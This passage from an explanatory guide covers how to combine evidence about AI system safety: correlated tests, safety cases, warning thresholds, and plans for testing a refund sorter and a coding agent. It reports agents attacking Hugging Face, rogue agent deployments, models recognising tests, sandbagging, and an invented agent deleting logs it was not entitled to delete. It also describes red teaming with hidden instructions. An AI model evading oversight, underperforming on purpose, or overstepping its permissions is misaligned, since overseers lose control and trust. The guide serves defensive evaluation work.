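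If the company knows nothing about how the errors are related, the chance of a defect after three passes could be as high as 3.4 per cent, which is higher than after one pass. This would happen if the tests all missed the same defective versions but rejected different good ones.

Different tests can easily share a source of error by accident. The clinic's doctors and its automated grader may both rely on the same outdated guideline, or one team may write every test and never think of patients on dialysis. A model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them. METR had a related problem when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, because it analysed the agents' records with AI models similar to those that had carried out the attack. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, as saying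 that this analysis was often swayed by the agents' reasoning and was "very credulous".

### A different test or more of the same?

After three passes, the company could pay for a fourth test. The table compares a fourth test that shares the weakness of the first three with one that doesn't. The two otherwise have the same 10 per cent error rates, and the version is assumed to pass whichever test is used.

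| Defective versions that the first three tests all miss for one reason | Chance of a defect after three passes | After a fourth pass, same weakness | After a fourth pass, different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.19% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 7.1% | 0.76% |

With a 5 per cent common cause, a fourth pass on the same kind of test slightly raises the chance of a defect. Good versions should sometimes fail by bad luck, so another pass can count against a version, as a very long clean record can. Even if the different test were less accurate, passing 40 per cent of defective versions instead of 10, a pass on it would still lower the chance of a defect from 1.7 to 0.8 per cent.

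Tests with different names may still overlap. For example, two companies may sell sets of medical questions that come from the same examination. For each test, the clinic can list where the questions came from, which harness and grader it used, who designed it and whether the model could have recognised it. Anything that is listed for every test is a possible common cause of their results.

Estimating how often all the tests miss the same defect is harder. One way is to run every test on models with deliberately planted defects. If none of 60 such models passes every test, the rule of three puts the share that would pass below about 5 per cent. But creating 60 separate defects takes a lot of work, and natural defects may be harder to find than planted ones.

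Repeating a single search also has a limit, which may not be apparent from its early results. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* compares two cases. In both, an attempt resolves a given problem 10 per cent of the time on average, and the correlation between attempts is 0.1. In the first case, every problem has some chance of being resolved, so enough attempts will resolve them all. In the second, 47 per cent of the problems have no chance of being resolved, and each of the rest has a 19 per cent chance. After ten attempts the results are fairly similar, with 52 per cent of the problems resolved in the first case and 46 per cent in the second. But the second search can never resolve more than 53 per cent, and only a different method could find what it misses. A red team that keeps trying variations on one kind of attack may have the same limit.

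### Safety cases

Bayes' rule is little help when nobody can supply the probabilities. The clinic can't calculate how well the results of a month of supervised use with volunteers apply to its other patients, but it can explain why it thinks the volunteers are similar enough. A safety case puts such explanations in writing, so other people can criticise them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers considered them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of the most advanced models could use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

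A safety case consists of claims, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. To support the claim that patients will get at most 1 dangerous reply in 1,000, the clinic might rely on four narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model met the limit on last year's questions | No dangerous replies to 3,000 random questions | The doctors marked by an outdated guideline |
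| Next year's questions will be similar | A month-by-month comparison of topics | A new drug, or a new group of patients |
| The model treats real patients as it treats test questions | A blind comparison of its answers to both | Clearly worse answers to real patients |
| The clinic is using the system it tested | Records of the model version, prompt and database | An update that the supplier didn't announce |

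The argument is that if all four claims are true, dangerous replies, which were rare in the test, will also be rare in use. If any claim is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, however strong the evidence for the others.

This structure allows a rough calculation that doesn't assume the errors are independent. If the clinic puts the chances that the four claims are false at 4, 3, 2 and 1 per cent, the chance that at least one is false is at most their sum, 10 per cent. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* applies the same rule to a series of checks. It adds that each error limit must hold given everything that happened earlier in the series, which a good average on a fixed set of examples doesn't establish.

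Some evidence belongs in a safety case because it makes other evidence more credible. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Both results affect how far to trust GPT-5's ability scores, but they can't be averaged with those scores because they don't measure what the model can do.

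The three ways of combining evidence can work together. The clinic could reject any model that exceeds its limit on dangerous replies, use Bayes' rule where it has measured error rates, and set out the rest of the evidence in a written argument.

### Which test should come first?

If a cheap test is enough to reject a model, an expensive one is unnecessary. The clinic could start with its format checkers and 100 marked answers, and have doctors mark 3,000 answers only if the model does well on those. Developers looking for dangerous abilities instead use cheap tests to decide which models need closer study. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. It has thresholds for general capability and early signs of hazard before the thresholds for hazardous abilities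 themselves.

An *early warning threshold* is a result that obliges the developer to start the more expensive tests. It must be far enough below the danger level to leave time for them. Suppose a developer believes that models become dangerous once they can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles every four months. If the developer runs the cheap test every three months and the expensive one takes a month, that length could double between one cheap test and the end of the expensive test triggered by the next. If weak elicitation might also make the cheap test understate ability by a factor of 1.5, the threshold should be 40/(2 × 1.5), or about 13 hours. If the developer ran the cheap test only every seven months, the length could double twice, and the threshold would have to be 40/(4 × 1.5), or just under 7 hours.

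A measure used to trigger a warning should rise whenever the dangerous ability does. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed in December that companies be required to show they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without triggering a warning based on perplexity alone.

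### What happens after a missed warning?

A missed warning undermines every later stage, because the expensive tests never run on the model that needed them. Suppose the cheap test misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and the expensive test misses 1 per cent of those it examines. The whole sequence then misses

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9 per cent

Halving the cheap test's misses would lower the overall miss rate to 6 per cent, while making the expensive test perfect would lower it only to 10 per cent. It therefore makes sense to set the cheap test's warning threshold low and accept many false alarms, since each one only leads to an unnecessary expensive test and doesn't block a good model.

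Any safeguards that the warning should have triggered will also start late. The mistake can carry over to later models if the developer argues that its next model is safe because it is only slightly more capable than this one, which nobody has examined properly.

Anthropic may have missed a warning in this way in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI systems could speed up AI research. After seeing a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it assessed, which left much less time to act on any warning.

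A developer can guard against missed warnings by running the expensive test on a few randomly chosen models that did not reach the cheap test's threshold. If one of them turns out to be dangerous, the threshold is too high or the cheap test is poor. The developer can also schedule a full assessment at fixed intervals, regardless of the cheap tests' results.

Models also need new tests after they change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers typically plan to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after deployment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations raise the risk. OpenAI must also consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating.

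A safety case makes it easier to see which tests to repeat. If the clinic's supplier replaces the model, the 3,000 marked answers came from a model that the clinic no longer uses. The comparison of patients' topics is still valid, and so is the proof that no model's output can alter a patient record. If only the drug database changes, the clinic can start by repeating the questions about drugs, but it should also repeat a random sample of the others in case the change has unexpected effects.

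### How real assessments combine their evidence

Three assessments by METR and a proposal by OpenAI, all from 2026, show how organisations combine evidence about advanced models or propose to do so. None of the four averages scores or calculates a probability of catastrophe.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR organised its evidence under *means* (what harm the agents could do), *motive* (whether they might attempt it) and *opportunity* (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). Rogue agents would need all three, so strong evidence that any one was missing would be enough to support a claim of safety. The evidence came from METR's own tests, information from the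 companies, an exercise in which someone attacked a company's systems from inside, and published sources.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. The conclusion depends on METR's judgement of how means, motive and opportunity fit together, and "plausibly" could mean a chance of 5 per cent or 50.

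In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to make the opposite case, that the model was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR (2026) reviewed versions of the report from February and March and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

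METR therefore accepted the conclusion without accepting all of the argument for it. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is useful evidence because it avoids the main weakness of the alignment tests, which is that a model can recognise an artificial situation. But this evidence only becomes available after release, so it can't support the decision to release a model. A few weeks without a major incident also do much more to rule out frequent, conspicuous failures than rare or hidden ones.

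METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR said that the company's February report did not adequately support this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true. A reviewer should say separately whether a claim is probably true and whether the developer's argument establishes it, because a developer that is right for bad reasons may be wrong about its next model.

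OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. They combine evidence partly by requiring approvals. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run.

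OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, since each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. thezvi thinks that full implementation would be far better than current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also like several levels of staff to have a veto, including the board and technical employees, so that the decision doesn't rest with one layer of management. That would partly protect against shared errors, because managers with the same incentives may all make the same mistake.

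### Do safety cases encourage one-sided arguments?

A developer that writes a safety case already knows which conclusion it wants. It can look harder for supporting evidence than for problems, and leave out results that don't fit, without making a false statement.

Selective reporting can have a large effect. Suppose the clinic's supplier runs ten independent tests with the same 10 per cent error rates and reports only three passes. A defective version has a 7 per cent chance of passing at least three tests out of ten, compared with 0.1 per cent for three out of three. A reader who knows that the supplier would have reported any three passes should put the chance of a defect at 1.7 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Selective reporting weakens the evidence here as much as the 5 per cent common cause does. The supplier can prevent this by publishing a list of its tests in advance and then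 reporting every result.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the more basic objection that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators form and test their own hypotheses, as scientists do, than check the claims in a company's safety case. She also wants them to publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work. She admits that this has limits, since METR did not publish the prompts or code from its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. She helped with that investigation but writes in a personal capacity.

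This is a good reason not to let the developer alone decide which questions a review covers, but a weaker objection to written arguments themselves. Somebody still has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use, and a written argument can include evidence that an outsider gathered independently.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outsiders examine both how an organisation built a system and what the system does, because each alone gives an incomplete signal of quality. They tried their method on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts about the method. They found early signs that it was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. They did not try to show that a better process leads to a better system, and neither tool resembles the most advanced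 models.

Reviewers can depend on the companies they review. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let companies redact their private information and withdraw silently before they approved its use. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Accenture has a closer tie to Anthropic, which chose it as its first "embedded evaluator" and will pay it directly for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture will have access comparable to an employee's, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant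 business with the laboratories they assess.

Developers can also assign people to look for evidence against their own case. OpenAI's guidelines call for written dissents in the form of *pre-mortems*, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. When Anthropic published its pilot report on misalignment risk in 2025, it also released two reviews, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team and one by METR. METR (2025) had access to an unredacted draft of the internal review, so it could start from criticisms that people inside the company had already made.

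Such a search works only if its findings can change the decision. The clinic could pay a doctor who had no part in choosing the model to spend two days building the best case for rejecting it, with access to every marked answer and red-team record. The clinic should decide beforehand which findings would delay the launch. If the doctor finds that nobody tested questions from dialysis patients, the clinic can test the model on such questions or send those patients to a nurse. Mentioning the gap in the safety case and launching anyway would leave those patients at the same risk.

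## What does a full plan look like for two different tasks?

An online shop wants a model to sort refund requests, and a web-hosting company wants a coding agent to change live systems. Both companies are invented, and every price below is an assumption, including $150 an hour for an engineer. A badly sorted request costs the shop a few dollars, while one bad change by the agent could take hundreds of websites offline, so the companies should spend their testing money differently.

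### Sorting refund requests

The shop gets 200,000 refund requests a year. The model would send each one to one of three queues (pay, ask for more information, or pass to a specialist), and the shop expects this to save $60,000 in the first year. The shop will use the model if a test shows, with 95 per cent one-sided confidence (only the upper bound matters), that its error rate is below 2 per cent. An error is any request that the model sends to a different queue from the one the shop's refund policy requires.

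An employee reads each sampled request and records the right queue, at $4 a label. The model passes if a model with a 2 per cent error rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of making as few errors.

| Labels | Cost | Most errors for a pass | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 1% | If it is 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2,000 | 4 | 44% | 13% |
| 1,000 | $4,000 | 12 | 79% | 27% |
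| 2,000 | $8,000 | 29 | 98% | 48% |

The model may get at most 0.8 per cent of the labels wrong in a sample of 500, or 1.45 per cent in a sample of 2,000. The limit is stricter for the smaller sample because chance affects its error rate more.

For a model with a 1 per cent error rate, going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 costs $4,000 and raises the chance of passing by 19 points. The extra labels are worth buying if using the model would gain the shop more than about $21,000. If the shop thinks there is only an even chance that the model is this good, that threshold doubles to about $43,000. The shop expects to save $60,000, so it buys 2,000 labels.

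### Choosing and labelling the requests

The shop draws the 2,000 requests at random from all of last year's, so that requests about unwanted Christmas presents appear in the right proportion. It keeps the blank, angry and barely readable requests, since the model will have to sort those too.

Before the test, the shop adjusts its prompt on 200 other labelled requests, for $800. These also serve as a pilot. If the model still gets ten of them wrong, the shop should improve the prompt or find another model before it pays for the main test.

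In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), government bodies from nine countries and the European Union call mixing the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes. They suggest using 70 to 80 per cent of the cases for adjustments and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. With 2,000 requests in the final test, the shop would need at least 4,700 more for adjusting its prompt, which would cost about $18,700. But they call the percentages a rule of thumb and say the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, so the shop can reasonably use only 200 requests for adjusting its prompt.

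Mistakes in the labels matter a lot when the limit is this strict. If the employee picks the wrong queue for 1 per cent of requests, a model with a true error rate of 1 per cent will appear to have an error rate of about 2 per cent, and its chance of passing falls from 98 per cent to about 4 per cent. A second employee should therefore reread the 40 or so requests on which the model and the label disagree. The shop mixes in 60 on which the two agree, so the second employee can't tell which are in dispute. These 100 readings cost $400.

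The 60 agreements are also a check for mistakes that the model and the first employee share. One such mistake among the 60 would suggest about 30 more in the whole sample, enough to change the result. Finding none would not rule out a few elsewhere in the sample. The first employee should therefore label the requests without seeing the model's answers, which might influence the employee when a decision is unclear.

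### Checking subgroups

Suppose 5 per cent of requests are in Spanish, and the model gets 10 per cent of those wrong but only 0.5 per cent of the rest. Its overall error rate is about 1 per cent, so it will almost certainly pass despite its much higher error rate on Spanish requests.

The shop therefore sets a separate 5 per cent limit on the error rate for requests in Spanish and for requests from business customers, who also send about 5 per cent of the total. Finding at most 8 errors in 300 labelled requests from a group is enough to show that its error rate is below 5 per cent. A model with a 2 per cent error rate in the group has an 85 per cent chance of passing. The main sample will contain about 100 requests from each group, so the shop needs 200 more from each, which will cost $1,600 in total. The shop leaves these extra requests out of the overall error rate.

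The whole test costs $10,800, plus less than $30 in fees for the model.

### When does the shop stop?

The shop stops the test and rejects the model at the thirtieth error in the main sample. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, this happens after about 600 labels on average and saves $5,600. If the model makes fewer than thirty errors, the shop labels all 2,000 requests. It doesn't add more requests if the model narrowly fails. If the supplier changes the model after a failure, the new version has to pass on fresh requests.

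After launch, an employee labels 200 random requests a month, which costs $800. The shop suspends the model if it gets seven or more wrong. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this would happen by chance about once in 20 years. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, the first check has an 88 per cent chance of catching it. A rise to 3 per cent would take two or three months to catch, on average.

### Letting a coding agent change live systems

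The hosting company gets 5,000 maintenance tasks a month, such as renewing a website's security certificate or moving a database. It wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks to involve a harmful action. An action is harmful if it loses customers' data, exposes it to someone else, or takes a website offline for more than ten minutes.

Running 29,960 random tasks at $5 each would cost about $150,000. Even if the model took no harmful action in any of them, the result would cover only the kinds of task in the sample, which might not include any with malicious instructions hidden in a file.

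The company can get more for its money by combining several kinds of evidence:

| Part | Assumed cost | What it establishes | What would stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks | $12,000 | The agent can't take certain actions through the approved route | A forbidden command gets through, or the agent has another route |
| Hazard analysis | $12,000 | Which kinds of harm to test for | A serious hazard that no test or safeguard covers |
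| Red teaming | $29,000 | How much effort the safeguards withstand | Any harmful action that the permission checks let through |
| 3,700 random tasks in a copy of the system | $76,250 | The agent proposes harmful changes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary tasks | Any harmful change |
| 54 planted harmful changes | $8,100 | Engineers who review changes miss fewer than 1 harmful one in 10 | Two missed changes |
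| Supervised release | $7.50 a task for review | How often the agent proposes harmful changes in real use | Two harmful proposals, or one that takes effect |

Everything before the release costs $137,350.

### Permission checks

The agent has no passwords of its own. It sends every command to a small gateway program, which passes on only the kinds of command on an approved list. As with the program in front of the clinic's patient records, an engineer can prove that the gateway never passes on a command to delete a backup. Even with this proof, a permitted command can still do harm. For example, a change to a website's settings can take the site offline.

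*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes two invented incidents that show what the gateway needs to check. In one, a customer support agent gets its permissions once, at start-up, so an attacker who takes over one of its components can use those permissions to reach billing and refunds. In the other, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to change any file, although the person who asked has no right to delete them. The gateway should therefore check every command separately, including who requested the task.

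The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Moving a customer's database doesn't qualify, so a company following this advice strictly would limit the agent to tasks like renewing certificates. A company that gives the agent riskier tasks needs a reliable way to undo mistakes. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) recommends being able to restore a known good state. The gateway can save a copy of whatever the agent is about to change, and engineers can time how long it takes to restore. Saved copies protect against data loss but can't undo a leak.

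### Looking for hazards

Before anyone attacks the agent, five people spend two days working out what could go wrong. They can use *system-theoretic process analysis*, a method from safety engineering. They list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and then work out what might cause that. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

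- The agent doesn't take it when it should, for example by failing to undo a change that broke a website.
- The agent takes it when it shouldn't, for example by restarting the wrong server.
- The agent takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, for example by deleting an old database before copying it.
- The agent stops too soon or continues too long, for example by moving only half of a customer's files.

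The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team that used this method on an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Nobody knows how many of the 50 would have caused an accident, and the guidebook warns that the quality of the results depends on the analysts' expertise. But even a few such findings would justify two days of work. The method gives no probabilities, so the company still has to run tests.

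Two engineers then spend two weeks trying to make the agent cause the harms on the list, using 1,000 runs in a copy of the system. They might hide instructions in a log file, write an ambiguous request, or make a tool fail halfway through a task. If they succeed, the company fixes the cause, repeats all the attacks and gives the engineers more time to look for new ones.

### Tests in a copy of the system

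The copy contains invented customer data and has no connection to the internet, so the agent can't harm outsiders as agents did in UK AISI's hacking test. The copy takes 200 hours to build. The company then gives the agent 3,700 random tasks from the past year. Programs check whether the websites still load and the data are intact, and an engineer spends three minutes reading each change. Both checks could miss damage that takes months to appear, such as a backup that nobody can restore.

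If none of the changes is harmful, the company can be 97.5 per cent confident that the agent proposes harmful changes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tasks. That upper bound is ten times the permitted rate, so at first an engineer has to approve every change before it takes effect.

A colleague writes 54 harmful changes and mixes them in with the agent's changes to test how many the engineers miss. If they miss at most one, the company can be 97.5 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 10 harmful changes. Engineers who catch 99 per cent of harmful changes have a 90 per cent chance of missing at most one in this test.

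If both limits hold, fewer than 1 task in 10,000 ends in harm while engineers approve the changes. Each limit has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the company can be at least 95 per cent confident in both. It therefore meets its requirement on the first day of the supervised release, for less than the cost of the random test.

This argument depends on the planted changes being as hard to spot as real ones. Engineers may also become less careful after approving thousands of harmless changes. The company should keep planting a few harmful changes during the release and set the gateway to discard any that an engineer approves.

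### A release that widens in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents incrementally. The hosting company could do it like this:

1. For the first month, the agent does only low-risk tasks, and an engineer approves every change. The company also runs some of the same tasks in the copy and compares the results, because the agent may behave differently if it recognises the copy as a test.
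2. The agent then takes on the full mix of permitted tasks, and an engineer still approves every change. After 47,400 tasks with at most one harmful proposal, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the agent itself meets the limit. This takes about nine and a half months.
3. The agent works without approval for 10 per cent of customers, then half, then all of them. Engineers read a random 5 per cent of its changes the next day. After any harmful action, they go back to approving every change until they have found the cause and repeated the tests it affects.

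The company starts counting tasks in the second stage, because 5,000 certificate renewals are poor evidence about moving databases. Even 47,400 tasks provide little evidence about rare kinds of task. If database moves make up 5 per cent of the work, the count includes about 2,370 of them, and with no failures the upper bound on their failure rate is about 1 in 790. The overall bound therefore applies only to the mix of tasks in the count. If database moves later become half of the work, the company needs to check again.

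The supervised tasks produce useful work as well as evidence. A task that takes an engineer 20 minutes by hand costs $50. With the agent, it costs $5 for the run and $7.50 for the review, so the company saves $37.50 per task from the first day.

Dropping the review saves only another $7.50 per task, and it may not be worth the risk. If the agent is just within the limit and engineers catch nine in ten of its harmful changes, reviewing 10,000 tasks costs $75,000 and prevents 0.9 harmful actions on average. The review is worth keeping if one harmful action costs more than about $83,000. If losing a customer's database costs more than that, the company could keep reviewing database moves permanently and let the agent renew certificates without review.

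### Why the plans differ

The shop spends about three quarters of its budget on labels for one random sample, while the hosting company spends less than 14 per cent of its budget on random runs. A model with a 1 per cent error rate makes about 20 errors in 2,000 requests, which is enough to measure the rate. An agent that causes harm in 1 task in 10,000 will probably cause none in 3,700 tasks, so the company needs other ways to find harmful actions and to stop them from taking effect.

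The two plans would differ less if the shop's customers started trying to fool the model. Someone who discovers a wording that always gets a refund may share it online, and last year's requests contain no examples of it. The shop could borrow from the hosting company's plan by adding an exact rule that sends every request above $200 to a person, whatever the model recommends. This caps the loss on each request, and a few days of red teaming would show how easy the model is to fool below that amount.

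### A checklist for writing a plan

Before testing, record:

- the decision, and what will happen after a pass and after a failure
- the claim, with its task, target population, conditions, threshold and the cost of each kind of mistake
- how many cases the test will use, the pass limit, and the chance that a good model will pass
- how the cases will be chosen, and which ones are only for the final test
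- who or what will grade the results, and who will settle disagreements
- the model version, the provider, the prompt, the tools, the settings and whether the safeguards are on
- when the test will stop, and what would suspend the model after launch

The International Network recommends *preregistration*, which means agreeing on the objectives and methods before collecting data. Before setting up the model, evaluators write the plan and a draft of the results report and get both approved. A dated draft with blanks for the numbers makes it hard to change the pass limit afterwards.

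After testing, report:

- the number of cases and failures, with an interval or upper bound, for the whole test and each subgroup
- every test that ran, including those that failed or stopped early
- the settings that the team tried and rejected
- any cases left out, and why
- any signs of cheating or of the model recognising the test
- the tasks, users and attacks that the tests did not cover

The team should also keep complete logs of what the model and any automated grader did, so that someone else can check the results.

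This is a lot of work for a small company, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that what evaluators with few resources should do first is an open question. They should probably start with the claim, the pass limit and the choice of cases, because nobody can credibly set these after seeing the results. A missing log is often easier to replace, by running the test again.

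No single official document covers both plans. The Network's guidance covers automatically graded tests but not red teaming or most of the problems specific to testing agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces a draft with a similar scope and says that such tests can't meet every objective. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what the hosting company needs. It presents a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, but it was published as a draft for comment.

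### When does a new version make old results unusable?

An error rate measured before a change to the model, the prompt or the tools is only a guess about the new system until someone tests it. The UK government recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

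The shop can test a new version for about $20 in fees by reusing the same 2,000 labels, because its employees labelled the requests rather than the model's answers. But the shop can't reuse them indefinitely. If it tries four versions that all have a 2 per cent error rate, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 17 per cent. The labels also stop being a fair test once someone has used the errors to improve the prompt. The monthly checks solve this problem by producing 2,400 fresh labels a year, which the shop has already paid for.

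The hosting company can't reuse its results this way, because each one depends on what the agent did. Another 3,700 runs in the existing copy, with an engineer reading each change, would cost $46,250. The proof about the gateway remains valid, but the count of supervised tasks restarts at zero.

If the supplier replaces its model every six months, a count that takes nine and a half months will never finish. The company must either keep approving every change or get the supplier to keep the old version available longer. It should settle this before signing the contract. The UK code recommends that developers offer access to specific versions and previews of new ones, which would also give the company time to test a replacement.

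Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. The International Network warns that providers may alter how they run a model, for example by storing its parameters less precisely to save money, and that this can be hard to detect from overall scores. The shop can run the same 200 labelled requests every week, for about $2, and investigate if the model suddenly gets more of them wrong.

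Results can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. ISO/IEC gives the example of self-driving cars, which developers tested when nearly all other cars had human drivers. As more cars drive themselves, those tests become less relevant. The shop would have a similar problem if customers started using chatbots to write their refund requests. A new refund policy would also make some of the labels wrong.

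It helps to decide in advance which tests each change requires. US regulators already let makers of medical devices do this. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to an AI-enabled device, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews this plan along with the application for the device, and the manufacturer then doesn't need a new application for each change in the plan. The shop and the hosting company could use a simpler version:

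| Change | Refund sorter | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or settings | Rerun the 2,000 labelled requests and the subgroup tests | Repeat the red team's attacks and the tasks in the copy, then restart the supervised count |
| New tool or permission | Treat it as a new system | Also repeat the permission proof and the hazard analysis |
| New refund policy or kind of task | Relabel the requests it affects | Test the new tasks in the copy, then approve every change they involve |
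| Different customers or requests | Label a fresh random sample | Draw fresh tasks and repeat the tests in the copy |

Some changes will not be on the list. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA also explains when a change still requires a new application. The two companies could treat any change they did not plan for as a new system until an engineer has explained in writing which old results still apply.
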